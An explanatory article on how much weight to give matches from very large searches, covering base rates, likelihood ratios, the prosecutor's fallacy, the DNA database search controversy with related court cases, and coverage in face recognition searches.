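# How to Weigh AI-Generated Matches from Very Large Searches

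## What a search hit is and how evidence changes a probability

A search hit is a record or person that software reports as matching the item or pattern being searched for. Police laboratories get hits when they compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of known people's profiles, and detectives get them when they run a camera image through face recognition software. Insurers and tax offices get thousands of them from programs that score every claim or return for signs of fraud. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now also produce hits when they search records for a culprit.

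In all these settings, a person has to decide how seriously to take the result. A comparison that seldom goes wrong will still produce many errors when a computer repeats it millions of times, so an impressive-looking hit can be more likely false than true. How much weight a hit deserves depends on how strongly the match points to one source, how likely the right person was to be among the searched records, and whether any later check is independent of the search. How strong the hit must be also depends on what a reviewer wants to do with it, since a hit that justifies opening a file may be much too weak to justify an arrest.

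Here, "trace" means the item of unknown origin, such as a bloodstain or a camera image, and "pool" means the full set of records or people that the search compares with it.

### Three kinds of search

When police compare one trace with many records, at most one person in the pool is the true source (leaving aside identical twins, who share a DNA profile). If the search returns five hits, at least four are false, and all five are false if the source is not in the pool.

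Fraud detection has a different structure. An insurer applies one test to every claim, and nobody knows beforehand how many are fraudulent, so five hits may all be right. Medical screening works the same way.

A licensing agency looking for people who hold two licences under different names has to compare every record with every other. A pool of N records contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a million records require about 500 billion comparisons. Suppose the records of two different people match by coincidence once in a billion comparisons. Searching the million records for one trace would then produce a false hit about once in a thousand searches, while comparing all the records with each other would produce about 500 false hits.

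People confuse these situations in court. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes three probabilities. The first is the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person, picked at random, has the same DNA profile as the trace. The second is the chance that this one profile is unique in a population, and the third is the chance that every profile in the population is unique. An expert who attributes a stain to a defendant needs only the profile in the stain to be unique, so a few coincidental pairs somewhere in a large database do not discredit a match to one particular trace.

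### Base rates and precision

The base rate is the share of true cases among everything a search or test covers. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, so the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Its software flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
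| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of reported hits that are correct. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. The software flags about eleven honest claims for each fraudulent one, even though it wrongly flags only one honest claim in a hundred.

The flags are still useful. An investigator who reads all 10,890 flagged files will find 900 frauds, against about 11 in the same number of files drawn at random. But precision depends on both the test and the population. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same software would flag 90,000 fraudulent claims and 9,000 honest ones, and its precision would be 91%. *Evaluating DNA evidence* (Balding, 2016) makes this point about medicine, where precision is called positive predictive value. It explains that people concentrate on a test's error rates because laboratories can measure them, although patients want to know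 how likely a positive result is to be right.

Doctors get this wrong too. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2017), a guide for barristers, describes a disease that affects 10 people in 1,000 and a test that detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 healthy people. Doctors who were given the test's error rates and the 1% base rate often put the chance that a patient who tested positive was ill at about 80%. Only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill, so the correct answer is about 7%. The doctors had confused the test's 80% detection rate with the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill.

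A base rate is also easy to confuse with the frequency of a clue. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, use the example of Joan, who works in a tall building, owns a briefcase, and may or may not be a lawyer. The percentage of women in the building who are lawyers is a base rate. The percentage who own briefcases, which they call an incidence rate, measures only how common the clue is. Anyone judging whether Joan is a lawyer needs both.

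### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule gives the same answer as the table without a million imaginary claims. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability P corresponds to odds of P/(1−P), and odds of O correspond to a probability of O/(O+1), so a probability of two thirds is the same as odds of 2 to 1. The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before one counts a given piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Then:

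posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. In the insurance example, a flag has a probability of 0.90 if the claim is fraudulent and 0.01 if it is honest, so the likelihood ratio is 90. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which corresponds to the 8.3% probability in the table.

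The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a match separately from the prior odds, which reflect what was already known. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) works through a DNA match in which the laboratory would detect a true match 99% of the time and the random match probability is 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.00001, or 99,000. If the prior odds that the defendant left the stain are 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 990 to 1 and the probability is 99.9%. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, the same laboratory result gives posterior odds of about 1 to 10 and a probability of 9%.

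A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with one specific alternative, and a figure of 99,000 compares the defendant only with an unrelated stranger. Relatives share much more DNA. For a profile measured at four places in the genome, with variants that each have a frequency of 10% in the population, the Federal Judicial Center puts the chance that an untested brother also matches at about 1 in 380, compared with 1 in 100,000 for an uncle. A match could also be a laboratory mistake, and Balding shows that the chance of a mistake has to be added to the chance of a coincidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the likelihood ratio of its report cannot be much above 10,000, however rare the profile.

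### How many false hits to expect

Let p be the chance that one comparison with the wrong person produces a hit, and let N be the number of wrong people in the pool. The expected number of false hits is N × p. The chance that one comparison yields no false hit is 1−p, so the chance that N independent comparisons all yield none is (1−p)^N, and the chance of at least one false hit is 1−(1−p)^N. For a pool of one million:

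| Chance of a false hit per comparison | Expected false hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

For DNA, p is the random match probability. Face recognition software instead computes a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are, and reports a hit when the score passes a threshold that the operator can set. The false match rate is the share of single comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches with no true source in the pool that return at least one hit.

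*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, gives the rate per search as roughly the rate per comparison times the number of records, provided that the rate per comparison is far below 1/N. This works because the expected number of false hits nearly equals the chance of at least one when N × p is small, as the lower rows of the table show. The formula assumes that comparisons behave like independent draws, which is not always true of real software. NIST describes one algorithm whose false positives grow with the pool as the formula predicts and another whose false positives do not.

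A hit is still evidence even when one false hit is expected. Balding imagines a crime on an island of 101 equally suspected people, where the culprit has a trait that 1 person in 100 shares. One islander turns out to have it, and nobody has tested the rest. On average, one of the other 100 would have it too, so the probability that this islander is guilty rises from 1 in 101 to one half. This is 1/(1 + N × p), where N is the number of other islanders and p is the fraction of people with the trait.

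### The prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite

The prosecutor's fallacy is treating a small chance of a coincidental match as an equally small chance of innocence. Statisticians call it transposing the conditional, because it swaps the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. In the Federal Judicial Center's example, a lawyer picked at random is almost certainly not an appellate judge, but an appellate judge picked at random is certainly a lawyer. The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss a match because other people might share it.

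Thompson and Schumann, who named both errors, illustrate them with an invented murder case. The killer left blood of a type that 1 person in 100 has. A detective notices that one of the victim's neighbours is wearing a bandage and puts the probability of his guilt at 10%. A test then shows that the neighbour has this blood type. The prosecution argues that there is only a 1% chance that the blood came from someone else, so he is 99% likely to be guilty. The defence argues that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have this blood type, so he is only one of 2,000 possible killers and the test has little relevance.

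Imagine 1,000 men against whom the other evidence is this strong. A hundred of them are guilty, and all hundred match. Of the 900 innocent men, nine match by coincidence. So 100 of the 109 matching men, or 92%, are guilty. In odds, multiplying 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 100 gives about 11 to 1.

The prosecution's 99% looks close enough here, but only because the neighbour was already a suspect. Had the police picked him out of the whole city by his blood type, with nothing else against him, his prior odds would have been 1 to 199,999, and the match would have raised his probability of guilt to about 1 in 2,000. In that situation the defence's number is right and the prosecution's is absurd. What makes the defence argument a fallacy in the original case is that it treats all 200,000 residents as equally likely killers and so throws away the bandage. A hit from a large search often arrives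 with no bandage at all, which is why the prosecutor's fallacy is the more dangerous of the two for anyone reviewing one. (Whether the size of the search also changes the worth of a DNA match is a separate dispute.)

Of the 73 undergraduates who read both arguments, 50 called the defence argument correct and 21 the prosecution argument, and only 16 saw that both were wrong. On average, they thought the detective's final probability of guilt should be 28%. In a companion experiment with 144 students, Thompson and Schumann varied only the wording of a hair match. When the expert gave a 2% chance that the suspect's hair would match if he were innocent, 22% of readers concluded that he was exactly 98% likely to be guilty. When the expert said that 2% of people would match, or 20,000 in a city of a million, 4% drew that conclusion. The students read short written summaries and had no chance to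 deliberate, so the percentages may not carry over to juries or fraud teams. Even so, the effect gives anyone designing the screen that shows a hit a reason to choose its wording carefully.

Experts make the same mistake under questioning. The Royal Statistical Society recounts the English rape case of Alan Doheny, in which an expert correctly gave the chance of finding that combination of DNA bands and blood groups as about 1 in 40 million. The prosecutor then asked how likely it was that the source was anybody other than Doheny, and the expert gave the same number. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. The judgment, summarised in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, gives the example of a profile that only 26 men in the United Kingdom share. A matching man with a convincing alibi placing him at the other end of England probably did not commit the crime. But if he was near the scene, the match becomes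 very significant, because it would be "almost incredible" for two of the 26 to have been there.

### "99% accurate" and "98% confidence"

In the insurance example, the software classifies 989,910 of the million claims correctly, so its maker could call it 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, because 999,000 of the claims are honest. For this reason, Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told the trade magazine GCN (2018) that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage. The standard report plots the rate of false matches against the rate of missed matches, because raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

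Published claims of "over 99%" usually depend on such a pair of numbers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes a round of NIST tests in which 45 of 105 algorithms reached that level on a pool of 1.6 million police mugshots. These algorithms missed fewer than 1% of true matches at a threshold that held the false positive identification rate to 0.3%. Only three algorithms stayed above 99% with a pool of 3 million and photographs taken at least 12 years apart. The 0.3% is a share of searches. If it were a share of single comparisons, each search of 1.6 million mugshots would return about 4,800 wrong faces.

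"98% confidence" is vaguer still. It may be a similarity score on a scale from 0 to 100, which is not a probability. It may mean that the software catches 98% of true matches, which does not limit how many false ones it reports. If it means that 2% of comparisons between different people pass the threshold, a search of a million records will produce about 20,000 false hits. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025) warns that even in statistics, a 95% confidence level does not give a 95% probability that the true value lies in the stated interval. A reviewer can read the label as a 98% chance that the hit is right only if the label is calibrated, meaning that about 98 of every 100 earlier hits with that label turned out to be right, and if those earlier searches had a similar pool and base rate.

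## Does a larger search weaken a match? The DNA database dispute

The question of whether the size of a search affects the worth of a DNA match arose when police began searching databases of known people's profiles. Before that, they tested only people they already suspected. Donnelly and Friedman (1999) report in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* that by October 1998 the English database held 360,000 entries and had matched 28,000 people to crime scenes. In what they call a confirmation case, other evidence has made someone a suspect and a DNA test then matches him to the trace. In a trawl case, police start with a trace and no suspect, and find one by searching the database.

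Suppose the matching profile has a random match probability of 1 in 10 million in both cases. Should a jury give the match less weight in the trawl case because a computer checked 100,000 people to find it? Two committees of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, said yes in 1992 and 1996. Most statisticians who have written about it since say no. The two sides agree on almost all of the arithmetic but disagree about what the reported number should measure.

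### Why two committees wanted a discount

The first committee's advice appears in *Forensic DNA Databanks and Privacy of Information*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1992 report on DNA evidence. The committee contrasted database searches with confirmation cases, in which the laboratory tests a single hypothesis, chosen beforehand, that this suspect left the trace. A database search tests a new hypothesis with every record, so the more records it covers, the more likely it is that one will match by luck. In the committee's example, 1 person in 10,000 has the profile, and a databank of 1,000 innocent people has about a 10% chance of containing it by coincidence.

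The committee therefore concluded that the match used to identify a suspect should not also be used as evidence against him at trial. Police could use the match as grounds for taking a new sample. The laboratory would then test additional markers (places in the genome where people's DNA varies), and the jury would hear only how rare the results at those markers were.

Donnelly and Friedman show how much evidence this rule can keep from the jury. Suppose the markers in the search have a match probability of 1 in 10 million and the additional ones 1 in a million. If the two sets are independent, a stranger would match on all of them with a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only "1 in a million". Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, pointed out that the rule also fails when a stain is too small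 or too degraded to yield more markers. The prosecution might then have to drop strong evidence altogether. They added that courts do not usually impose such a rule when police find a suspect by searching fingerprints or photographs.

The second committee dropped the ban but kept the reasoning behind it. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, uses coin tosses to explain that reasoning. If someone tosses 20 coins, the chance that all of them land heads is about one in a million, so 20 heads would be good evidence that the coins are biased. But if the 20 tosses are repeated several million times, 20 heads will probably come up at least once even with fair coins. The committee held that searching a database is like repeating the tosses, because each additional profile is another chance of a coincidence.

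It recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database. With 100,000 people on file, a probability of 1 in 10 million becomes 1 in 100. The result is the expected number of coincidental matches, and when that number is small, it is close to the chance of at least one such match. The FBI's DNA Advisory Board took a similar position in 2000.

The 1996 report also contained a separate argument, which the statistician Anders Stockmarr developed in *Likelihood Ratios for Evaluating DNA Evidence* (1999). Stockmarr rejected the coin-toss argument and used likelihood ratios instead. As Donnelly and Friedman report it, he objected to the hypothesis that one particular man is the source. Nobody had any reason to single this man out before the search, so the data themselves suggested the hypothesis, and statisticians distrust hypotheses chosen that way. The hypothesis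 that the source is somewhere in the database, however, could have been stated before the search. Its likelihood ratio is the usual one divided by the number of people in the database, which is the same discount as the committee's.

### The reply: everyone else on file has been ruled out

Balding and Donnelly argue that the court wants to know whether the defendant left the trace, and that the people in the database are "not collectively on trial". The DNA evidence is that the defendant's profile matches while the other profiles in the database do not. The other comparisons don't change the probability that this particular defendant would match by coincidence.

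The other people's failure to match is some evidence against the man who did. If one of them had left the trace, that person would have matched. The search has ruled them out, so fewer people could be the source. Balding and Donnelly conclude that a single hit is slightly stronger evidence after a search than the same match in a confirmation case.

They ask the reader to imagine two trials with the same evidence. In one, a shaky eyewitness identification leads police to a man whose DNA then matches. In the other, a database search finds the man and police later obtain the same shaky identification. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both juries hear the same facts, and it is hard to see why the order of discovery should matter. (In practice the hit may influence the witness, which weakens the identification but leaves the DNA evidence as it was.)

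Their test case is a database that holds everyone on earth. If the laboratory makes no mistakes and exactly one person matches, that person must be the source. Yet a search of everyone was bound to find a match, so if a match loses value as it becomes easier to find, this one should be worthless. The 1996 committee accepted that a search of the whole population would be conclusive, and said that the analysis must take account of a database that covers a large share of the population. But its formula divides by the size of the database, so the value it gives a match can only fall as the database grows. Donnelly and Friedman observe that the committee never explained at what point the value should start to rise.

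The idea that every extra comparison weakens a match also causes trouble with smaller databases. Suppose police already have a strong suspect whose DNA matches, and as a precaution they also search a database and find nobody else. The idea implies that this reassuring result weakens the case, and that a defence lawyer should demand searches of every database in the country. Or suppose police test one suspect after another until someone matches, as happens, more or less, in many ordinary investigations. Such a search is nearly certain to end in a match, so by the same logic the match would provide almost no evidence.

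Donnelly and Friedman say that the committee chose the wrong coin experiment, because it may involve no biased coin at all, whereas a crime-scene stain certainly came from somebody. They suggest throwing one coin known to be biased into a piggy bank full of ordinary-looking ones. A tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about half the time. This is strong evidence that the coin that always landed heads is the biased one, and the ordinary results from the others make the evidence slightly stronger.

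Donnelly and Friedman accept that a larger search is more likely to turn up a coincidental match, so the committee's figure, the random match probability multiplied by the database size, is still useful for planning a search.

### Two likelihood ratios from one hit

A short derivation shows where the two sides disagree. Let n be the number of people on file, U the number of possible sources who are not on file, and p the random match probability. Before the search, each of these people is equally likely to be the source. The search returns exactly one hit, a man whom Donnelly and Friedman call Matcher.

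If Matcher is the source, he is certain to match, and each of the other n−1 people on file has probability 1−p of not matching. The probability of the search result is then (1−p)^(n−1).

If Matcher is not the source, someone else is. That person may be on file, but then the result could not have happened, because he would have matched. The alternative is that the source is one of the U people off file, which has a probability of U/(n−1+U). In that case, Matcher matches by coincidence with probability p and the others again fail to match, which gives p(1−p)^(n−1). Dividing the probability of the result if Matcher is the source by its probability if he is not gives:

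likelihood ratio for "Matcher is the source" = (1/p) × (n−1+U)/U

In a confirmation case, where nobody else is tested, the ratio is 1/p. The extra factor is always at least 1 and measures what the exclusions add.

Now take Stockmarr's question, whether the source is in the database. If so, the source matches and the other n−1 people do not, which again has probability (1−p)^(n−1). If the source is not on file, any one of the n people could be the coincidental match, so the probability of exactly one hit is n × p × (1−p)^(n−1). Dividing gives:

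likelihood ratio for "the source is in the database" = 1/(n × p)

Suppose that 10 million people could have left the trace, 100,000 of them are on file, and the match probability is 1 in 10 million. U is then 9,900,000.

| | Is Matcher the source? | Is the source in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9,999,999 | 1 to 99 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 10.1 million | 100 |
| Posterior odds | 1.01 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
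| Probability | just over 50% | just over 50% |

Although the likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 100,000, both posterior odds equal 1/(p × U). They must agree because, once the search has excluded everyone else on file, "the source is in the database" and "Matcher is the source" describe the same situation. Stockmarr's hypothesis was far more probable before the search because it covered 100,000 people, and its smaller likelihood ratio exactly offsets that advantage.

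With the same numbers, the exclusions usually add little. If police had picked Matcher at random and tested nobody else, his probability would have been 50.0%. Ruling out 99,999 other people raises it to 50.3%. But if half of the 10 million were on file, a single hit would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If all but one were on file, the odds would be 10 million to 1.

People make mistakes when they combine a likelihood ratio from one column with prior odds from the other. A juror who hears "100" and applies it to Matcher's own prior odds will put the odds that Matcher is the source at about 1 to 100,000. An investigator who applies 10 million to the prior odds that the source was on file will get about 100,000 to 1. Donnelly and Friedman's main practical objection to the 1996 approach is that it encourages the juror's mistake, because jurors consider whether this defendant left the stain and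 will naturally assume that any number from the expert bears on that question.

A degraded stain makes the difference easier to see. If only a few markers survive and the match probability is 1 in 10,000, a database of 100,000 innocent people should produce about ten coincidental hits. Suppose the search returns only one. The likelihood ratio for the source being in the database is then 0.1, so the result makes it less likely that the source is on file. But the match raises the probability that Matcher himself is the source from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000, so it would be wrong to read the ratio of 0.1 as evidence that helps to clear him. The probability for the database as a whole falls because the search has excluded everyone else in it, and Matcher gains only a small part of the probability they lost.

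### Why a trawl case can still be weaker

A trawl case is still weaker than a confirmation case. The DNA evidence may be equally good in both, but in the confirmation case something else pointed to the suspect before the test. Donnelly and Friedman calculate how much prior suspicion it takes to outweigh the benefit a trawl gets from excluding everyone else in the database. If the database holds 100,000 of 10 million possible sources, the suspect in a confirmation case needs to be only about 1% more likely than the average person to be the source. Even if it holds half of them, he needs to be only twice as likely. If the earlier evidence made him 1,000 times as likely, the match would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, compared with 1.01 to 1 for a man found by searching the smaller database.

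This probably explains much of the instinct behind the two committees' advice. A hit with no other evidence to support it deserves more caution, but that caution belongs in the prior odds. Discounting the likelihood ratio as well counts the same weakness twice.

The assumption that everyone is equally likely to be the source at the start can matter more than the choice between the two ratios. Offender databases list people with arrests or convictions, and for some crimes these people may be more likely to be the source than the average resident. If each person on file is ten times as likely to be the source as each person off file, the posterior odds rise from 1.01 to 10.1, which is a probability of 91%.

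### Attempts at a settlement

Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps (2003), in *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy and the Two-Stain Problem*, proposed looking at the posterior odds instead of arguing over the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio depends on how the hypotheses are worded, even when the different wordings are equivalent once the search results are known, whereas the posterior odds are the same for all of those wordings. The 1996 committee had come close to this proposal when it advised experts who use Bayes's rule in court to show the posterior probabilities for a range of prior odds, because jurors have to judge the other evidence for themselves.

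*Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2017) explains why this does not remove every difficulty. Courts usually expect the expert to supply the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. But some likelihood ratios contain prior probabilities. The ratio for Matcher does, because it includes U, and deciding how many people off file could have left the trace is not a laboratory question. Stockmarr's ratio has the advantage of needing only the size of the database and the rarity of the profile, both of which a laboratory can supply, but it answers a question that the jury is not asking. Balding and Donnelly's solution is to report plain 1/p, as in a confirmation case. This slightly favours the defendant because it leaves out the small contribution of the exclusions.

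In *The DNA Database Search Controversy Revisited*, Geir Storvik and Thore Egeland (2007) started from the committee's approach. They showed that the product of database size and match probability is approximately a P-value for the hypothesis that the source is not in the database, meaning the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. They argued instead for a conditional test, which takes into account what the search found, and showed that its P-value is directly related to the likelihood ratio and the posterior probability. They concluded that even statisticians who do not use Bayes's rule should not use the product to measure the evidence.

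The newest *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which American judges consult, appeared in 2025. In its DNA chapter, Kaye describes both schools and reports that the dominant view in the journals is that the match probability should not be adjusted, "at least, not as a matter of mathematics". Kaye quotes a 2021 review by Sjerps that calls the controversy mathematically solved. Kaye finds less agreement about whether experts should present the match probability, the product, or some combination of the two, and does not prescribe one.

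### What American courts allowed juries to hear

In *United States v. Jenkins* (2005), a search of Virginia's database had led police to the suspect in a Washington murder. The trial judge excluded the DNA evidence because scientists disagreed about the right statistic, but the District of Columbia's highest court reversed that decision. The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *People v. Nelson* (2008), which concerned a 1976 murder. Both courts reasoned that nobody disputes how to calculate either number, so the rules against unsettled science do not exclude them. The remaining question was relevance, and both courts allowed the unadjusted match probability.

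The choice hardly mattered in *Nelson*, because the match probability was so small that multiplying it by the number of people in any real database would have left it far below one in a trillion. It mattered a great deal in the trial of John Puckett, whom a San Francisco jury convicted in 2008 of murdering a nurse, Diana Sylvester, in 1972. The DNA in the stain had degraded, and the partial profile had a match probability of about 1 in 1.1 million. The search covered about 338,000 people, and multiplying the match probability by that number gives roughly 1 in 3, but the judge allowed the jury to hear only the 1 in 1.1 million figure.

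Neither number is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Suppose that a million men not on file were each as likely as he was to be the source. By the formula above, the hit alone would give odds of 1.1 to 1 that he was the source, or a 52% chance. With three million such men, the chance would be 27%. A juror who took "1 in 1.1 million" as the chance of innocence would have greatly underestimated it, and "1 in 3" would have been right only by luck. With a profile this common, the jury would have learned more from an estimate of how many untested men probably shared it.

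In his 2009 article *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, Kaye agreed with the outcome of such rulings but not with their reasoning. He argued that the courts' opinions lacked persuasive value because they avoided the dispute among statisticians, and he offered a fuller justification for the unadjusted number. Most later courts, including the highest court of Massachusetts in *Commonwealth v. Bizanowicz* (2011), have followed the earlier rulings. In *People v. Turner* (2020), the California Supreme Court suggested that the adjusted number is irrelevant when a profile is extremely rare but might be admissible when the profile is relatively common. Kaye writes in his chapter of the 2025 manual that it is not clear why or how to draw this line.

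### The Arizona pairs

A different kind of search also came up in Sylvester's case. Arizona's crime laboratory had compared the profiles in its own database with each other. Among about 65,000 people, it found 122 pairs who matched at 9 of the 13 markers then in use, 20 pairs who matched at 10, and one pair who matched at 12, according to Probably?'s *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a post on a philosophy and statistics blog. Defence lawyers cited such counts as a sign that DNA profiles are much less rare than experts claim.

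Most of the surprise comes from the number of comparisons. A database of 65,000 people contains about 2.1 billion pairs, and each pair can match at 9 of 13 markers in 715 ways. Suppose, for illustration, that two unrelated people match at any one marker with a probability of 7.5%. The chance that a given pair matches at exactly 9 of the 13 is then about 1 in 25 million, so 2.1 billion pairs should produce about 83 such matches. If police search the same database for a single trace, they should expect about 0.003 such matches. They would not treat a nine-marker match as a hit anyway, because the two profiles differ at the other four markers.

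This rough model predicts only about three pairs matching at ten markers, but 20 were found. Relatives, duplicate records and shared ancestry all raise the count. According to one analysis cited in Kaye's chapter, the Arizona excess is hard to reconcile with the standard theory. The chapter also cites studies from Australia and New Zealand in which the observed and expected numbers agreed well after the researchers allowed for relatives and population structure.

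The clearest check comes from New Zealand, where researchers traced the matching pairs. Their database held 10,907 profiles with six markers each, or about 59 million pairs. The theoretical match probability was about 1 in 50 million, so they expected about one match, but they found ten. Eight were pairs of twins or brothers, and one came from a man who had given a second sample under a false name. Only one pair appeared to be unrelated, which is close to the expected number. The result supports the quoted figures for strangers but shows that they can be far off for brothers.

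### What the conclusion assumes

The finding that a search does not weaken a match rests on a simplified case in which two profiles either match or do not, and the true source always matches. If the search can miss the true source, a failure to match no longer excludes anyone completely. With a miss rate of 5%, each person who did not match keeps about a twentieth of their original weight as a possible source. Balding and Donnelly show that these non-matches still strengthen the case against the person who matched, but by less than complete exclusions would.

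The calculation also assumes that the profile's rarity is known. If the true match probability in the worked example were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10 million, Matcher's probability would fall from 50% to 9%.

It also assumes a single hit. If two people on file had matched, the probability that the source was in the database would be 67%, but each of them would have only a 33% chance of being the source. A reviewer therefore has to be clear about which of these two probabilities a number represents.

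Relatives matter most when the profile is very rare. In the worked example, one untested brother hardly changes the result, because the 9.9 million untested strangers account for nearly all of the doubt. But if the match probability were 1 in a trillion, the odds that Matcher is the source would be about 100,000 to 1 with only those strangers counted. Adding one equally suspected brother with a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing the profile would cut the odds to about 9,000 to 1.

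Laboratory error has a similar effect. If the laboratory wrongly reported a match once in a million comparisons with innocent people, the chance of a false match in the worked example would rise from 1 in 10 million to 11 in 10 million, and Matcher's probability would drop to about 8%. Donnelly and Friedman note that only errors that would falsely implicate this person count. They expect such errors to be rarer in trawl cases than in many confirmation cases, because laboratories profile the trace and the database sample at different times and often in different places.

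## How likely it is that the right person was in the pool

A search's coverage is the probability, before the search is run, that the true source is in the pool. In the worked DNA example, 100,000 of 10 million equally likely sources were on file, so coverage was only 1%. Investigators seldom know a search's coverage. A detective with a still from a shop camera usually can't tell whether the man in it has ever had a police photograph taken, and a confident-looking result doesn't prove that he has.

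### Searches that always return someone

Many face recognition systems rank every record by similarity and return the best candidate, or the best 50, even when the resemblance is weak. If the right person is not in the pool, "any result from 1-to-N facial ID has to be a false identification", as the computer scientist Kevin Bowyer (2026) wrote in the abstract of a conference talk on detecting such cases.

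Suppose the software puts the right person first in 95% of the searches in which that person is in the pool. If coverage is 20%, the top candidate is right in 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%, of all searches. The search produces a name whether or not the right person is in the pool, so getting a name does not raise the 20%.

When the source must be in the pool, the best candidate deserves attention. For example, if a camera in a locked office films a thief, and only the 40 people who swiped in that night could have been there, coverage is close to 100%. Researchers call this a closed-set search, and a search in which the source may be absent an open-set search. Open-set searches are much harder. *LocalScore* (Su, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading system that recognises people by their whole bodies. In closed-set tests, the system puts the right person among its top 20 candidates more than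 90% of the time. In open-set tests, with a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of people who are not in the pool, it misses about 55% of those who are.

*FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the FBI tested its face search before putting it into use. The FBI searched 926,000 photographs for people it knew were among them, and the list of 50 candidates included the right person 86% of the time. In real casework, that share could be far lower because the right person may not be in the database. The FBI had also set a requirement for false positives, but it dropped that test as irrelevant because officers would treat the list only as a source of leads. GAO objected that nobody can judge the system's accuracy without both rates. A further test in 2017 covered shorter lists but still did not measure how often searches matched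 the wrong people.

### The odds that a single hit is right

Now suppose that the software reports only records that pass a threshold, and that a search returns exactly one hit. Let c be the coverage, d the chance that the search detects a source who is in the pool, N the number of records, and p the false match rate. A single hit can come about in three ways:

- The source is in the pool, the search detects him, and nobody else passes the threshold. This has probability c × d × (1−p)^(N−1).
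- The source is not in the pool, and one of the N people in it passes by coincidence. This has probability (1−c) × N × p × (1−p)^(N−1).
- The source is in the pool but the search misses him, and one of the others passes by coincidence. This has probability c × (1−d) × (N−1) × p × (1−p)^(N−2).

When N is large and p is small, N−1 is practically N and the powers of 1−p cancel. The probabilities of a wrong hit then add up to (1−c+c−cd) × Np, which is (1−cd) × Np. Dividing the probability of a right hit by this sum gives:

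odds that the hit is right ≈ cd / ((1−cd) × Np)

Here cd is the chance, before the search, that it will find the right person, and Np is the expected number of false hits. The table assumes a pool of 10 million and a search that detects 90% of the sources who are in it, and gives the probability that a single hit is right.

| False match rate | Expected false hits | 5% coverage | 50% coverage | 95% coverage |
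|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 4.5% | 45% | 85.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 32% | 89% | 98.3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 82% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

When the search should produce one false hit on average, the probability that the hit is right equals cd, which was the chance of success before the search. The search has produced a name without raising that chance. Even when only one search in a hundred would produce a false hit, low coverage leaves an 18% chance that the hit is wrong.

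The formula agrees with the result from the DNA dispute. If all possible sources are equally likely and U of them are not in the database, coverage is N/(N+U). If detection is certain, cd/(1−cd) becomes N/U and the odds become 1/(p × U). The size of the database, N, cancels out because each extra record adds both a chance of a coincidental match and a chance of including the source.

### Why a larger pool can help or hurt

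Outside that simple case, extra records can add many coincidental matches while barely raising the chance that the source is in the pool. Slooten and Meester derive the same odds for a search that never misses. They show that doubling a pool makes single hits more reliable on average only if it more than doubles the odds that the source is in the pool.

If a regional police force searches a million records with 40% coverage, a 90% detection rate and a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a single hit has an 85% chance of being right. If the force then adds 9 million records from distant regions and coverage rises only to 50%, that chance drops to 45%. If coverage had started at only 5% and the same addition had raised it to 50%, the chance would have risen from 32% to 45%.

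These are averages over all single hits, and a reviewer who knows which record matched can be more precise. In the force's enlarged pool, a single hit on one of the original million records is right 87% of the time, slightly more often than before, because the search has also checked 9 million other people and found no match. But a single hit on one of the added records is right only 15% of the time, and those records now produce nearly 60% of single hits. So a larger search can lower the share of hits that are right without weakening the case against a particular person.

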